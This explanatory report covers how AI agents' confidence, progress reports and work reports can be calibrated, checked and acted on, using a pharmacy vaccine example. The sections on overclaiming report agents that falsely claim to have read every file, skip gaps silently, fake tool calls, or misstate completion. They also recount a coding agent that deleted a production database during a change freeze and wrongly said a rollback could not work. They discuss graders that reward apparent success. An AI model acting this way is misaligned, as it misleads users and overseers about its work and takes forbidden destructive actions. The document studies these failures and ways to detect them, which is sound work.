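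A prompt like this could improve calibration by making the reviewer find real faults, or just by making it lower all its estimates. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell for solved and failed tasks. Claude's fell by 8 points for solved tasks and 16 for failed ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, so the prompt may have helped these models find real faults, though neither difference was statistically significant. The prompt lowered GPT's estimates by about the same amount for both, 11 points for solved tasks and 12 for failed ones.

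Someone with a record of past outcomes can make that kind of reduction without a prompt, and can choose the right size. Platt scaling replaces a score s with

1 / (1 + e^(−(as + b))),

where a and b are the values that best fit the past outcomes. GPT's ordinary estimates were about 38 points too high on average, and the prompt removed only 12 of those points. Platt scaling could remove all of them, and it reduced ECE to 0.01. But an ECE of 0.01 is easy to reach when success rates are known, and always saying 35% would have given 0. As long as a is positive, the formula also keeps the scores in the same order, so GPT's weak ranking stayed as weak as before.

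Asking a different company's model to judge the work doesn't remove the overconfidence either. On 25 tasks, GPT gave Gemini's changes an average 51% chance of success, and Gemini gave GPT's changes 91%. Agreement between models didn't make their predictions reliable, since all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks before starting work, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

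### Newer models and longer runs

The models in that study solved at most 35% of their tasks, so they would have looked badly overconfident if they habitually said about 70%. On easier tasks, the same habit would look like good calibration. But Lin and colleagues also found overconfidence on easier tasks when they tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 300 HotpotQA questions in August 2026. The model answered 72% correctly, but its confidence estimates were about 25 points too high early in a run. Late in a run they were about 61 points too high, though that figure rests on only 13 estimates. An older open model, Qwen2.5-32B, answered fewer questions correctly (66%) but was better calibrated.

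Agents are also overconfident during long web searches. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that search agents were 77% confident on average halfway through a run but succeeded only 31% of the time. Their confidence was better calibrated at the last step, though still much too high. So overconfidence has persisted at least up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Later models may do better, but a builder would need to measure their calibration to know.

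Lin and colleagues also ran two small open models on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. They compared the agents' stated chance of success with a forecast based only on the number of steps taken so far.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 51% | 32% |
| Error in stated confidence, first ten steps | 12 points too low | 30 points too high |
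| Error in stated confidence, last ten steps | 42 points too high | 83 points too high |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| AUROC of the step number | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The step number predicts success well because successful runs usually finish early. On the easiest kind of task, Qwen took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time. On the hardest, it took 46 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time. A run that is still going at step 45 is therefore probably failing, but the agents' confidence did not fall nearly enough to reflect this. Llama's AUROC was below 0.5, so it tended to be more confident in the runs that failed.

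This seems to conflict with the falling confidence in the coding study. The results differ partly because Kaddour and colleagues looked at the same fraction of every run, while only the slow runs reach step 45. Kaddour's estimates also came from a separate reviewer instead of the agent doing the work.

A single average can hide these changes. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B was 17 points underconfident at the first step and 32 points overconfident at the sixth. A correction fitted to all steps together cut the overall error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the errors at late steps almost unchanged. A builder who uses confidence during a run therefore has to check it separately at each stage.

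For Llama on ALFWorld, a similar correction brought the calibration error below 0.001 by giving almost every step the same probability, about 11%. The resulting forecast would have ranked first on calibration alone, even though its AUROC was 0.498, which is no better than chance.

Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can also give the wrong chance of finishing the whole job. Suppose a job has two steps that each succeed half the time, and the agent correctly says 50% for each. The product is 25%. But if both depend entirely on the same thing, such as whether the agent has opened the right stock list, they succeed or fail together and the real chance is 50%. If each step can succeed only when the other fails, the real chance is zero.

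In ALFWorld, the agents' confidence in individual steps gave little warning of mistakes. They were about 85% confident in the action that was their first mistake. After that mistake, only 10% of Qwen's runs and 8% of Llama's still succeeded. The others often failed because the agent used up its remaining steps undoing the damage.

### Signals from the run and from inside the model

A builder can also estimate the chance of success without asking the agent. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it writes. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, turn these probabilities into such an estimate with a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration. The method summarises a finished run in 48 numbers, which describe how the probabilities change between steps, how much they vary within a step, how the run begins and ends, and how long it is. It then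 combines these numbers in a formula like the one for Platt scaling, using weights fitted to past successes and failures.

The table compares stated confidence with a version of this method that drops uninformative numbers. SimpleQA has factual questions, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and HLE has very hard questions from experts.

| | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.454 | 0.656 |
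| ECE, whole-run method | 0.068 | 0.102 | 0.031 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.655 | 0.593 | 0.614 |
| AUROC, whole-run method | 0.752 | 0.706 | 0.644 |

Calibration improved far more than ranking, especially on HLE. Much of the calibration gain on HLE may come from learning that the agent rarely succeeds, and recalibrating the agent's stated confidence could also account for that. The comparison therefore makes the method look better than it is, although the AUROC gains on SimpleQA and GPQA are real improvements in ranking.

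The method also needs past runs of a similar kind. When Zhang and colleagues fitted it to multiple-choice questions and applied it to HLE, it ranked runs as well as when fitted directly to HLE (AUROC 0.645), but its scores were no longer usable as probabilities, with ECE rising from 0.031 to 0.504. Fitting it to seven sets of questions together worked better. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, this version had a lower ECE than one fitted to GAIA itself (0.118 against 0.142), but it ranked runs less well (AUROC 0.647 against 0.686).

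A model's internal activations may contain more information than its output probabilities. In the earlier experiment with corrupted code results, a classifier could detect the corruption from the activations even when the model had accepted the result. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tried to predict the success of whole runs from activations in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, using three open coding models and three kinds of task (shell commands, database queries and Python programs).

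One of their methods measures how far the model's internal state moves between stages of a run. The other averages the internal state at the end of each action, compresses it to 64 numbers, and fits a formula to past outcomes. The second method had a higher AUROC than Holistic Trajectory Calibration in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, with an average of 0.76 against 0.70. The first method did best in the ninth.

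These results are promising but narrow. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, no run was longer than ten turns, and the comparison did not include stated confidence. The methods also require access to the model's activations, which companies usually don't give to customers. The pharmacy's supplier could use the methods with an open model that it runs itself.

### Training on eventual outcomes

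Instead of correcting an agent's confidence afterwards, a developer can train the agent to state better numbers. In Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, the agent states a confidence c at every step, and once the run is over it receives the reward

1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. This is one minus the Brier score for that estimate, and the agent earns most on average by stating the true probability. If the real chance of success is 30%, saying 30% earns 0.79 on average and saying 90% earns 0.43.

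Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded runs in ALFWorld, TextWorld's text games, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The control used only the number of steps so far and the length of the agent's output. The last column shows how well the trained confidence ranked runs after Hathidara controlled for step count and output length.

| AUROC | Before training | After training | Control | After training, position and length removed |
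|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

Training raised AUROC in all three settings, but in two of them, step number alone would have ranked the steps better than the trained signal did. The values in the last column are still well above the untrained model's 0.48 to 0.53 on the same measure, so the agent had learned something beyond its position in the run. This helped most in WebShop, where position explained little of the trained signal.

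Hathidara then trained the agent while it was acting in ALFWorld, using four variants of the reward. The main comparison used only the first three steps of each run, to limit the effect of a step's position in the run. On those steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent's success rate on the tasks stayed at about 20%.

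ECE over all steps fell much more sharply, from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of that drop came from the agent lowering its average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%, which was closer to the 6% of steps that belonged to successful runs.

The trained agent mainly became better at recognising which tasks it would fail. It did not become clearly better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, although a similar agent in TextWorld did improve at this in the first few steps. The vaccine agent could use such a confidence score to choose which deliveries to leave to the pharmacist. The score would help much less if the agent had entered the same delivery twice and had to decide which version to keep.

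### Acting on a threshold

A confidence score is useful only if it changes what someone does. Lin and colleagues trace the basic rule to Chow, who showed in 1970 that the confidence a system needs before it acts depends on the downsides of its options, not on the system itself.

Suppose the vaccine agent has entered a delivery, and p is the probability that the entry is right. Using a wrong entry costs the pharmacy $200 on average in cancelled appointments and wasted time. Having the pharmacist check it costs $20. Discarding the agent's work and entering the delivery by hand costs $60, and she also has to do this if her check finds a mistake. The expected costs are:

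| What happens | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| The agent acts on its entry | (1 − p) × $200 |
| The agent asks for a check | $20 + (1 − p) × $60 |
| The agent stops and a person does the job | $60 |

Acting has the lowest expected loss when p is above about 86%, and stopping has the lowest when p is below about 33%. In between, the agent should ask.

These limits assume that the pharmacist catches every mistake. If she misses half of them, the expected cost of asking rises to $20 + (1 − p) × $130, and asking is worthwhile only when p is between about 69% and 71%. The share of mistakes the checker catches can therefore matter more than the exact confidence score.

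The limits apply to real probabilities, so the supplier has to find out what the agent's numbers mean. Suppose the supplier lets the agent enter 200 past deliveries for which the right answer is known:

| Stated confidence | Deliveries | Entries that were right | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 to 100% | 120 | 84 (70%) | Ask |
| 70 to 86% | 60 | 30 (50%) | Ask |
| 50 to 69% | 20 | 4 (20%) | Stop |

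If the agent applied the limits to its stated confidence, it would act on the first group and ask about the other two, at a total cost of $11,560. Applying them to the measured success rates would cost $8,760. Asking about every delivery, regardless of score, would cost $8,920, so the scores save only $160. Most of the benefit comes from learning that the agent should never act alone on this job. To save much more, the supplier would need a score that ranks deliveries well enough that more than 86% of the entries in some group are right.

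Even the $160 is uncertain, because the success rate in the last group is based on 20 deliveries. Its 95% range is about 6% to 44%, which includes the 33% limit. The supplier also chose the responses after seeing these outcomes, so it should test them on another set of deliveries before using them.

The failed transfer to HLE shows that the same score can correspond to a very different error rate on unfamiliar work, even when higher scores still go with fewer mistakes. The test deliveries therefore have to resemble those the agent will handle. The supplier should also compare the score with simple facts, such as the number of steps taken or items in the delivery, which may predict mistakes just as well.

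Once the threshold is in use, entries below 33% don't go ahead, so nobody finds out whether they would have been right. To find out, the supplier has to let a small random share of them go ahead under supervision and weight the results as the pharmacist did with her stock checks.

A fixed limit also works less well when the possible gains and losses change during a job. Lin and colleagues point out that two runs with the same chance of failure can need different responses, because a short question would fix the problem in one but come too late in the other. If the vaccine agent is 80% sure that the stock has spoiled, asking helps a lot before it orders the stock destroyed but not afterwards.

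## Checking an agent's report of what it has done

An agent's report at the end of a job is mostly about what has already happened, so someone can compare it with a record, unlike the agent's stated confidence about an outcome that nobody knows yet. Suppose the pharmacist asks the vaccine agent to read 40 delivery papers and list any delivery that arrived warm. The agent answers, "I read all 40 papers, and every delivery arrived cold."

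Four questions about this answer are easy to mix up. Did the agent do the work? Did it get the right result? Is its report true? And if the report is false, did the agent mean to mislead her? The software's log of opened files answers the first question. The pharmacist can answer the second by reading the papers herself, and the third by comparing the agent's statements with what she has found. The answers don't always go together:

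| What the agent did and reported | Work done? | Right result? | True report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened 25 papers, claimed to have read 40, and all 40 deliveries happened to be cold | No | Yes | No |
| Opened 40, misread the only warm delivery, and reported that all were cold | Yes | No | Only about the reading |
| Opened 25, missed a warm delivery among the rest, and reported that it had read only 25 | No | No | Yes |

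Checking only the result would not catch the agent that skipped 15 papers and happened to be right. The agent that admitted to reading only 25 papers failed the task, but the pharmacist knows from its report that she has 15 left to read.

She can answer the first three questions without knowing what the agent intended. She can reject the claim about 40 papers once she sees 25 in the log. Evidence of intent would have to come from the model's reasoning or activations, which customers often can't see.

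### Incomplete reviews reported as complete

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* compares reports with records in this way for agents that review files. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks, including a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a decision on whether a payment service is ready for release (221 files) and a check of 240 mathematical proofs. The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, each in its maker's own coding software, and four open models in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review, without pressuring them to hide anything.

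To measure what an agent had read, the researchers first listed the lines of text that appeared in only one file. They counted a file as touched if at least one of its unique lines appeared in a tool result. Seeing the file's name was not enough. If the agent had started other agents, called subagents, to do part of the job, the files they read counted too.

In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. A language model then sorted these runs by what the agent had told the user:

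| Outcome | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | |
| Incomplete, and the agent admitted it | 152 | 19.6% |
| Incomplete, and the agent did not mention the gap (omission) | 213 | 27.5% |
| Incomplete, and the agent claimed to have read everything (explicit overclaim) | 409 | 52.8% |

Omissions and explicit overclaims, which the researchers call misleading, make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. In one explicit overclaim, Claude Sonnet 5 opened 1 of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In one omission, GPT-5.6-terra opened 136 of 221 files and reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, because a program can compile a file without showing the agent its text, but many users would assume that the agent had read all the files. In one honest report, Claude Opus 5 said that it had read 74 of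 the proofs line by line and that the main gap was 113 unread proofs in one group.

Counting only explicit overclaims would make some models look much more honest than they are. Grok-4.6 explicitly overclaimed in 10% of its incomplete reviews, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 5. But Grok-4.6 didn't mention the gap in another 66%, which Opus 5 never did, so Grok-4.6 misled the user more often overall (76% compared with 59%).

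A file counts as read even if the agent read only one line of it. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines, so the 67.9% figure understates how much the agents skipped. An unopened file isn't always a mistake, since a sensible reviewer may have good reason to skip it. The stronger finding is that most agents did not tell the user that their reading was incomplete.

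The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the runs consistently, though this does not show that it sorted them correctly. It assessed each incomplete run eight more times, and for 91.1% of these runs it chose the same category every time. Most disagreements between its assessments were about whether a run was an omission or an explicit overclaim, which does not affect the 80.4% figure.

The percentages don't apply to ordinary work. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, mostly by trying out versions on Claude Opus, and simpler sets of files did not reliably lead to false reports.

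### Missed defects and delegation

The researchers planted one to four defects in each task, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off, and checked which ones the agents reported.

| What the agent told the user | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Omission | 42.0% |
| Explicit overclaim | 58.2% |
| Admitted the gap | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Those that admitted a gap missed even more, partly because many admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. Whether an agent found a defect depended mainly on what it had read, since agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Someone still has to read the files an agent skipped, and an honest report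 lets the user know this.

In a separate experiment with six models, the researchers required the agent to use subagents in 600 runs and prohibited subagents in another 600. With subagents, the share of planted defects that the agents reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%, and the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

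Delegation reduced the share of all runs that produced a misleading report from 46% (276 of 600) to about 31% (183 of 600), because many more reviews were complete. But when a review was incomplete, the agent was even less likely to admit it than it was without delegation.

### False claims in real coding sessions

Agents also make false claims in real use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* examines 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between software developers and coding agents. Each report came from a different randomly chosen session, and the researchers compared its claims with the earlier conversation and tool results. They found that 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the record contradicted or that went beyond what the record could support, and 57 contained three or more.

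The true share may be higher, because the researchers left claims undecided when they lacked the evidence to check them. The sessions also came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs alongside public code, so results may differ for company projects.

To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, the researchers used another sample, of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were false or corrected. Some claims fit more than one kind.

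| Kind of false claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after 225 tests had passed, but it had pushed the change to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when its directory listing contained 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a lack of sound without having isolated it |
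| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a new version as "deployed and healthy" on the basis of a check of the old one |

Overstated success may make up a smaller share of all false claims than of the ones developers notice. They are likely to notice when software that an agent called finished doesn't work, and less likely to notice a wrong count.

Most of these agents had done real work. In one case, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it had to work with, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung at the next attempt. The test result was genuine, but it only showed that the plugin started with the stand-in. In the same way, the vaccine agent might see that the thermostat accepted a new setting and report that the refrigerator has recovered.

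After a challenge, sorting out the problem typically took three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer.

### How well a detector finds false claims

The same researchers built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to check a report before anyone has challenged it. The detector receives the report and the record of the work up to that point. It picks out the checkable claims, looks for evidence, and labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, giving an excerpt and a reason for each label. The four kinds of false claim guide its search. For a claim of success, for example, it checks whether the agent covered everything the claim includes.

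For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The published rates imply these counts:

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims flagged by mistake, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |

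FaithDetector's headline score is a macro-F1 of 93.06%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged claims that really are unfaithful (421 of 463, or 90.9%), with recall, the share of unfaithful claims that the detector flags (421 of 484, or 87.0%):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 88.9%.

FaithDetector misses 13% of false claims, and about one in eleven of its alarms is false. Its 93% is a macro-F1 score, the average of its F1 score for false claims and its F1 score for faithful claims, which is 97.2%. It is not the share of false claims that FaithDetector finds.

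Precision also depends on how common false claims are, as with probe A's alarms. About 21% of the claims in this test were unfaithful. If only 2% were, about 44% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

The comparison may favour FaithDetector, because the researchers who labelled the claims also designed the detector and its categories. They acknowledge that the labels and the detector could share errors. They also left out the claims they could not decide, which are probably the hardest ones. Still, FaithDetector found many more false claims than the simple question did, with fewer false alarms, so how the model checks the claims clearly affects how well it detects false ones.

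A more basic limit is that FaithDetector checks a report only against the record. If probe A wrongly shows 5.1 °C and the agent reports "the refrigerator is at 5.1 °C", the claim matches the record but is false.

### Progress reports during a task

Some software uses an agent's progress reports to decide whether to let it continue. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested such reports on τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers. In the telecom tasks, an agent must fix problems such as a slow connection. The researchers required the agent to end each message to the customer with a tag for one of four stages: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. They determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the system and checking its state.

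Four of the eleven models that ran all the telecom tasks usually left out the tag. Among the others, reliability depended heavily on the stage:

| Share of correct tags | Before acting | Partly done | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 91 to 99% | 6 to 12% | 87 to 89% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

The figures for GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6 Astra come from scoring that allowed extra formatting around their replies. If the required format had been strictly enforced, GPT-6 Astra would have scored zero at every stage.

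The agents understated their progress more often than they overstated it. For the five models that did worst when the task was partly done, 82 to 90% of the wrong tags at that stage indicated an earlier one, and 10 to 18% indicated completion. GPT-6 Astra's wrong tags after completion also indicated an earlier stage. Understating progress can do harm too. If the vaccine agent lowers the thermostat and then reports that it is ready to lower it, the software may make it lower the setting again.

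False claims of completion can become common when an agent's tools and responsibilities change. In a second set of scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The share of false completion reports rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, though the agents completed no more of the task. Some agents may have meant that their own part was over. Because the test made both changes at once, it doesn't show which caused the rise.

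The researchers then let agents carry out whole tasks under two stopping rules. The completion rate was 13 percentage points lower for agents that had to report their stage than for agents whose runs ended when they made no more tool calls. Premature claims of completion ended only 1.6% of the runs that required reports, while missing reports ended 22.7%. The two groups also had different instructions, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole gap.

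### Declaring success too early or never

An agent that sees the world through a camera may have trouble telling whether it has finished a task. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Done, But Not Sure* with 1,000 tasks, such as turning on a lamp, in simulated houses. The agents received only camera images, with no signal that an action had worked, and had to end each task with a report. The researchers scored separately whether the agent had reached the goal and whether it had also reported this correctly.

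Two models that reached the goal about equally often could differ greatly in how often they reported correctly. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal in 40.4% of tasks, and 37.1% of tasks also ended with a correct report. InternVL3.5-38B reached it in 39.9% of tasks, but only 17.4% also ended with a correct report. InternVL often kept moving around after it had finished. In 201 of the 399 tasks in which it reached the goal, it used up its remaining steps without reporting.

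Other models reported too readily. GPT-5.4 gave a false report in 54.0% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, in 69.9%. Depending on the model, the agent had made no progress in 65 to 88% of the cases where it falsely reported success. Chen and colleagues say the agent may have misjudged what it saw, or may have used the report as a default way to end the task.

They also tried telling agents when an object was out of reach or something blocked their path. The share of tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro finished and correctly reported rose by 13.0 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 became more cautious. Its false reports fell by 23 points, but it ran out of steps without a report more often and gained only 0.9 points overall.

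### The Replit database and developers' own tests

A false report can also hide a way to undo the damage. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, posted on X that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his production database during a freeze on changes. By his account, the agent told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable. What the agent said is known mainly from Lemkin's posts. He described it as lying, but he could check the claim about the rollback whether or not the agent meant to deceive him, and the claim would have done much more harm if he had believed it.

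Developers now test whether their models make false reports, and publish many of the results in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a model. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work.

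Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports broader alignment tests of a later model, including longer tasks and impossible ones. Impossible tasks are useful here because any claim of success is false. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5.5 has the best overall score so far on its automated behavioural audit, but the audit covers many kinds of behaviour, so that score doesn't measure how often the model falsely claims to have finished a task. OverclaimBench tested Opus 5, not Opus 5.5, which may do better.

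### Why agents give false reports

Training may reward agents for appearing to succeed. A grader that sees only the final message may score a confident claim that the work is complete above an honest report that part of it is missing. There is some direct evidence of this effect. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate tool results, learned to add assurances of success, which raised its scores from a judge without making the simulation more accurate. OpenAI also blamed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

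OpenAI responded by training o3 on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came later, yet OverclaimBench found that they were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The training may not have carried over to tasks that are long but possible, or rewards may be only part of the cause. Or perhaps models in training nearly always did the work they reported, so they never had to learn the difference between finishing a task and claiming to have finished it. OverclaimBench can't distinguish between these explanations, because they all predict the same false reports.

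Agents losing track of what they have done is unlikely to explain most of the false claims in OverclaimBench. The largest set of files took up only 76% of the text that the most limited of the eight company models could handle at once, and an agent that had opened only one proof had little to keep track of. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Missing information is a more plausible cause when an agent delegates, because it may see only its subagents' summaries and not what they read.

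Misjudging the state of the task is most plausible when the agent has to infer it, for example from camera images or from a test that covers only part of the software. It may also happen with text. In OverclaimBench, a model given a single faulty proof sometimes restated the faulty step in its correct form and then approved the proof. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and described that instead of the one in the file. This could explain why an agent approves a faulty proof, but not why it claims to have read 239 proofs that it never opened.

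The progress reports don't fit any of these explanations well. Rewards for apparent success would not lead agents to understate their progress. Misjudging the stage can't be the whole cause, because telling the models the true stage in the scripted tasks did not generally close the gap. Most failures in those tasks were missing reports or tool calls made in place of a report. A builder can run a similar test by giving the agent a list of the files it has opened just before it writes its report. The agent had probably lost track if the false claims disappear, but a better memory won't help if they remain.

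### Checking a report claim by claim

A checker can use the same method whatever the cause. Suppose the pharmacist asked the agent to read the 40 delivery papers, list any warm deliveries and keep the refrigerator in range overnight. In the morning it reports: "I read all 40 papers. At 03:05 I lowered the thermostat to 4 °C. The refrigerator is back in range. Someone had left the door open."

A reviewer first splits the agent's report into claims that could be true or false independently. For each one, she decides what record would support it before she looks, so that she doesn't settle for whatever evidence the agent mentions. She then attaches the record she finds and marks the claim.

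| Claim | Record to look for | What she finds | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent read all 40 papers | Log of opened files | 31 papers | Contradicted |
| It lowered the thermostat at 03:05 | Log of commands | A command at 03:05 to set 4 °C | Supported |
| The refrigerator is back in range | Probe readings after 03:05 | No readings after 03:00 | No record |
| Someone had left the door open | Door sensor or a witness | Nothing | No record |

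The record must cover the same object, time and version as the claim. A normal reading from 02:30 would not support the claim that the refrigerator is back in range, just as a health check of the old software was no evidence about the new version. To check a claim about "all" of something, the pharmacist should compare two lists to get the names of the nine unopened papers, not just the number.

Checking claims can't reveal what the agent left out, so she also has to compare the report with her original request. She had asked for a list of warm deliveries, and the report doesn't mention one. An agent graded only on false claims could score perfectly by claiming very little. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* therefore recommends scoring the report separately from the task and marking down reports that hedge so much that they hide real progress.

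A claim with no record to support it may still be true. Someone may really have left the refrigerator door open. The agent can correct its report without withdrawing all of it: "I read 31 of the 40 papers. At 03:05 I sent a command to set the thermostat to 4 °C. I have not read the probes since, and I don't know why the refrigerator warmed up."

The reports in FaithDetector's test had about six decidable claims each, few enough for a person to check in an important case. For routine reports, ordinary software can compare the files opened with the files requested, and a detector can check the claims that need interpretation. A person can then concentrate on the claims that decide what happens next. If the pharmacist is about to use the vaccine, for example, she should check the temperature before checking the door.

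Records used to check an agent's report should come from software that the agent can't edit. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the evaluation organisation METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, according to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. Even a genuine log of a command to change a thermostat doesn't show that the thermostat received the new setting.

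## Verifying before and after an action

Before an agent sends a thermostat a new setting, it can check that the temperature reading behind the command is right. After sending the command, it has to check the thermostat to find out whether the setting was received. Both checks take time, and an agent that checked everything would get little done, so the builder has to decide which checks are worth making.

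### When a check pays

A check before an action is worth making when

p × s × L > c,

where p is the probability that the action would be a mistake, s is the share of such mistakes that the check catches, L is the loss from a mistake, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose only probe A sounds an alarm, and the agent is about to order the stock destroyed, which would waste $20,000 if the alarm is false. By the earlier calculation, the chance of that is 67.6%. If the pharmacist can take a manual reading that costs $50 and catches 95% of false alarms, the reading saves an expected 0.676 × 0.95 × $20,000, or about $12,800. If the agent is instead about to change the thermostat, and a mistaken change costs $5 to correct, the same reading saves about $3. The reading is worth $50 only if a mistaken action would cost more than about $78.

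The formula leaves out the cost of delay and the cost of wrongly blocking an action that was right. Suppose the delay costs $100 and, in 5% of real alarms, the refrigerator has cooled down again before the pharmacist measures it. She then blocks the order and patients get spoiled vaccine, at a cost of $100,000. This adds 0.324 × 0.05 × $100,000, or about $1,600, to the expected cost. The reading still saves about $11,100, but the wrongly blocked orders cost far more than the reading itself.

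Checking an agent's inputs also does nothing about the agent's own mistakes. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) accounts for this in a rule for choosing between a cheap check and a stronger one. Suppose the agent makes its own mistake in 10% of jobs, 4% of its inputs are wrong, and a failed job costs $1,000. A check that catches 95% of wrong inputs instead of 80% is then worth at most $5.40 more per job ($1,000 × 0.9 × 0.04 × 0.15).

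A check is useful only if its result could change what the agent does next. If the pharmacist would destroy the stock whatever the manual reading showed, she can skip the reading. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this old result from decision theory. In its example, an agent remembers a customer's address from sixty days ago and is about to ship either printed documents or something valuable. The memory is the same in both cases, but only the valuable shipment justifies checking it.

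Their analysis also shows that an agent should sometimes decline to act without checking. Suppose the address is wrong with probability 28%, a check costs $2 and is right 95% of the time, and not shipping costs $30. If L is the loss from shipping to a wrong address, the expected costs are:

| What the agent does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Ships without checking | 0.28 × L |
| Checks, and ships only if the check confirms the address | $11.06 + 0.014 × L |
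| Does not ship | $30 |

The $11.06 is the $2 cost of the check plus the expected cost of a 30.2% chance that it rejects the address. The agent should ship without checking if L is below about $42, and check first if L is between $42 and about $1,350. Above that, it should not ship, because the remaining risk would cost too much even if the check confirmed the address. A more reliable check would raise the $1,350 limit.

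Wang and colleagues used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment with contacts, messages and device settings, to test a program that makes such decisions. They changed some of the facts in the agent's memory. Without checks, 66.7% of cases ended in a harmful action. When the agent checked everything, 23.7% still did, possibly because some facts could not be checked and some checks gave wrong answers. With the program, none did, and it spent 38% less on checks than the agent did when it checked everything. But the program let an action go ahead in only 44% of cases, compared with 63% with full checking.

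In a second environment, AppWorld, a simpler version of the program still allowed harmful actions in 7.9% of cases. The agent completed 28% of its tasks with the program, 35.5% with no checks, and 11% when it checked everything. Counting harmful actions is therefore a poor way to judge a check unless the builder also counts the good actions that went ahead, since an agent that declines everything does no harm.

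### What to check before acting

Most of the errors that a builder can expect have a matching check, and each check misses something:

| Question | What the check stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Is the value plausible? | A temperature of 500 °C | 5.1 °C from a jammed probe |
| Is it recent? | 5.1 °C measured before a power cut | A new reading from a probe that has drifted |
| Does it have the right unit? | "41" with no unit | A value that another program labelled wrongly |
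| Is it about the right object? | A reading from the refrigerator next door | A reading from probe A after someone has moved it next door |
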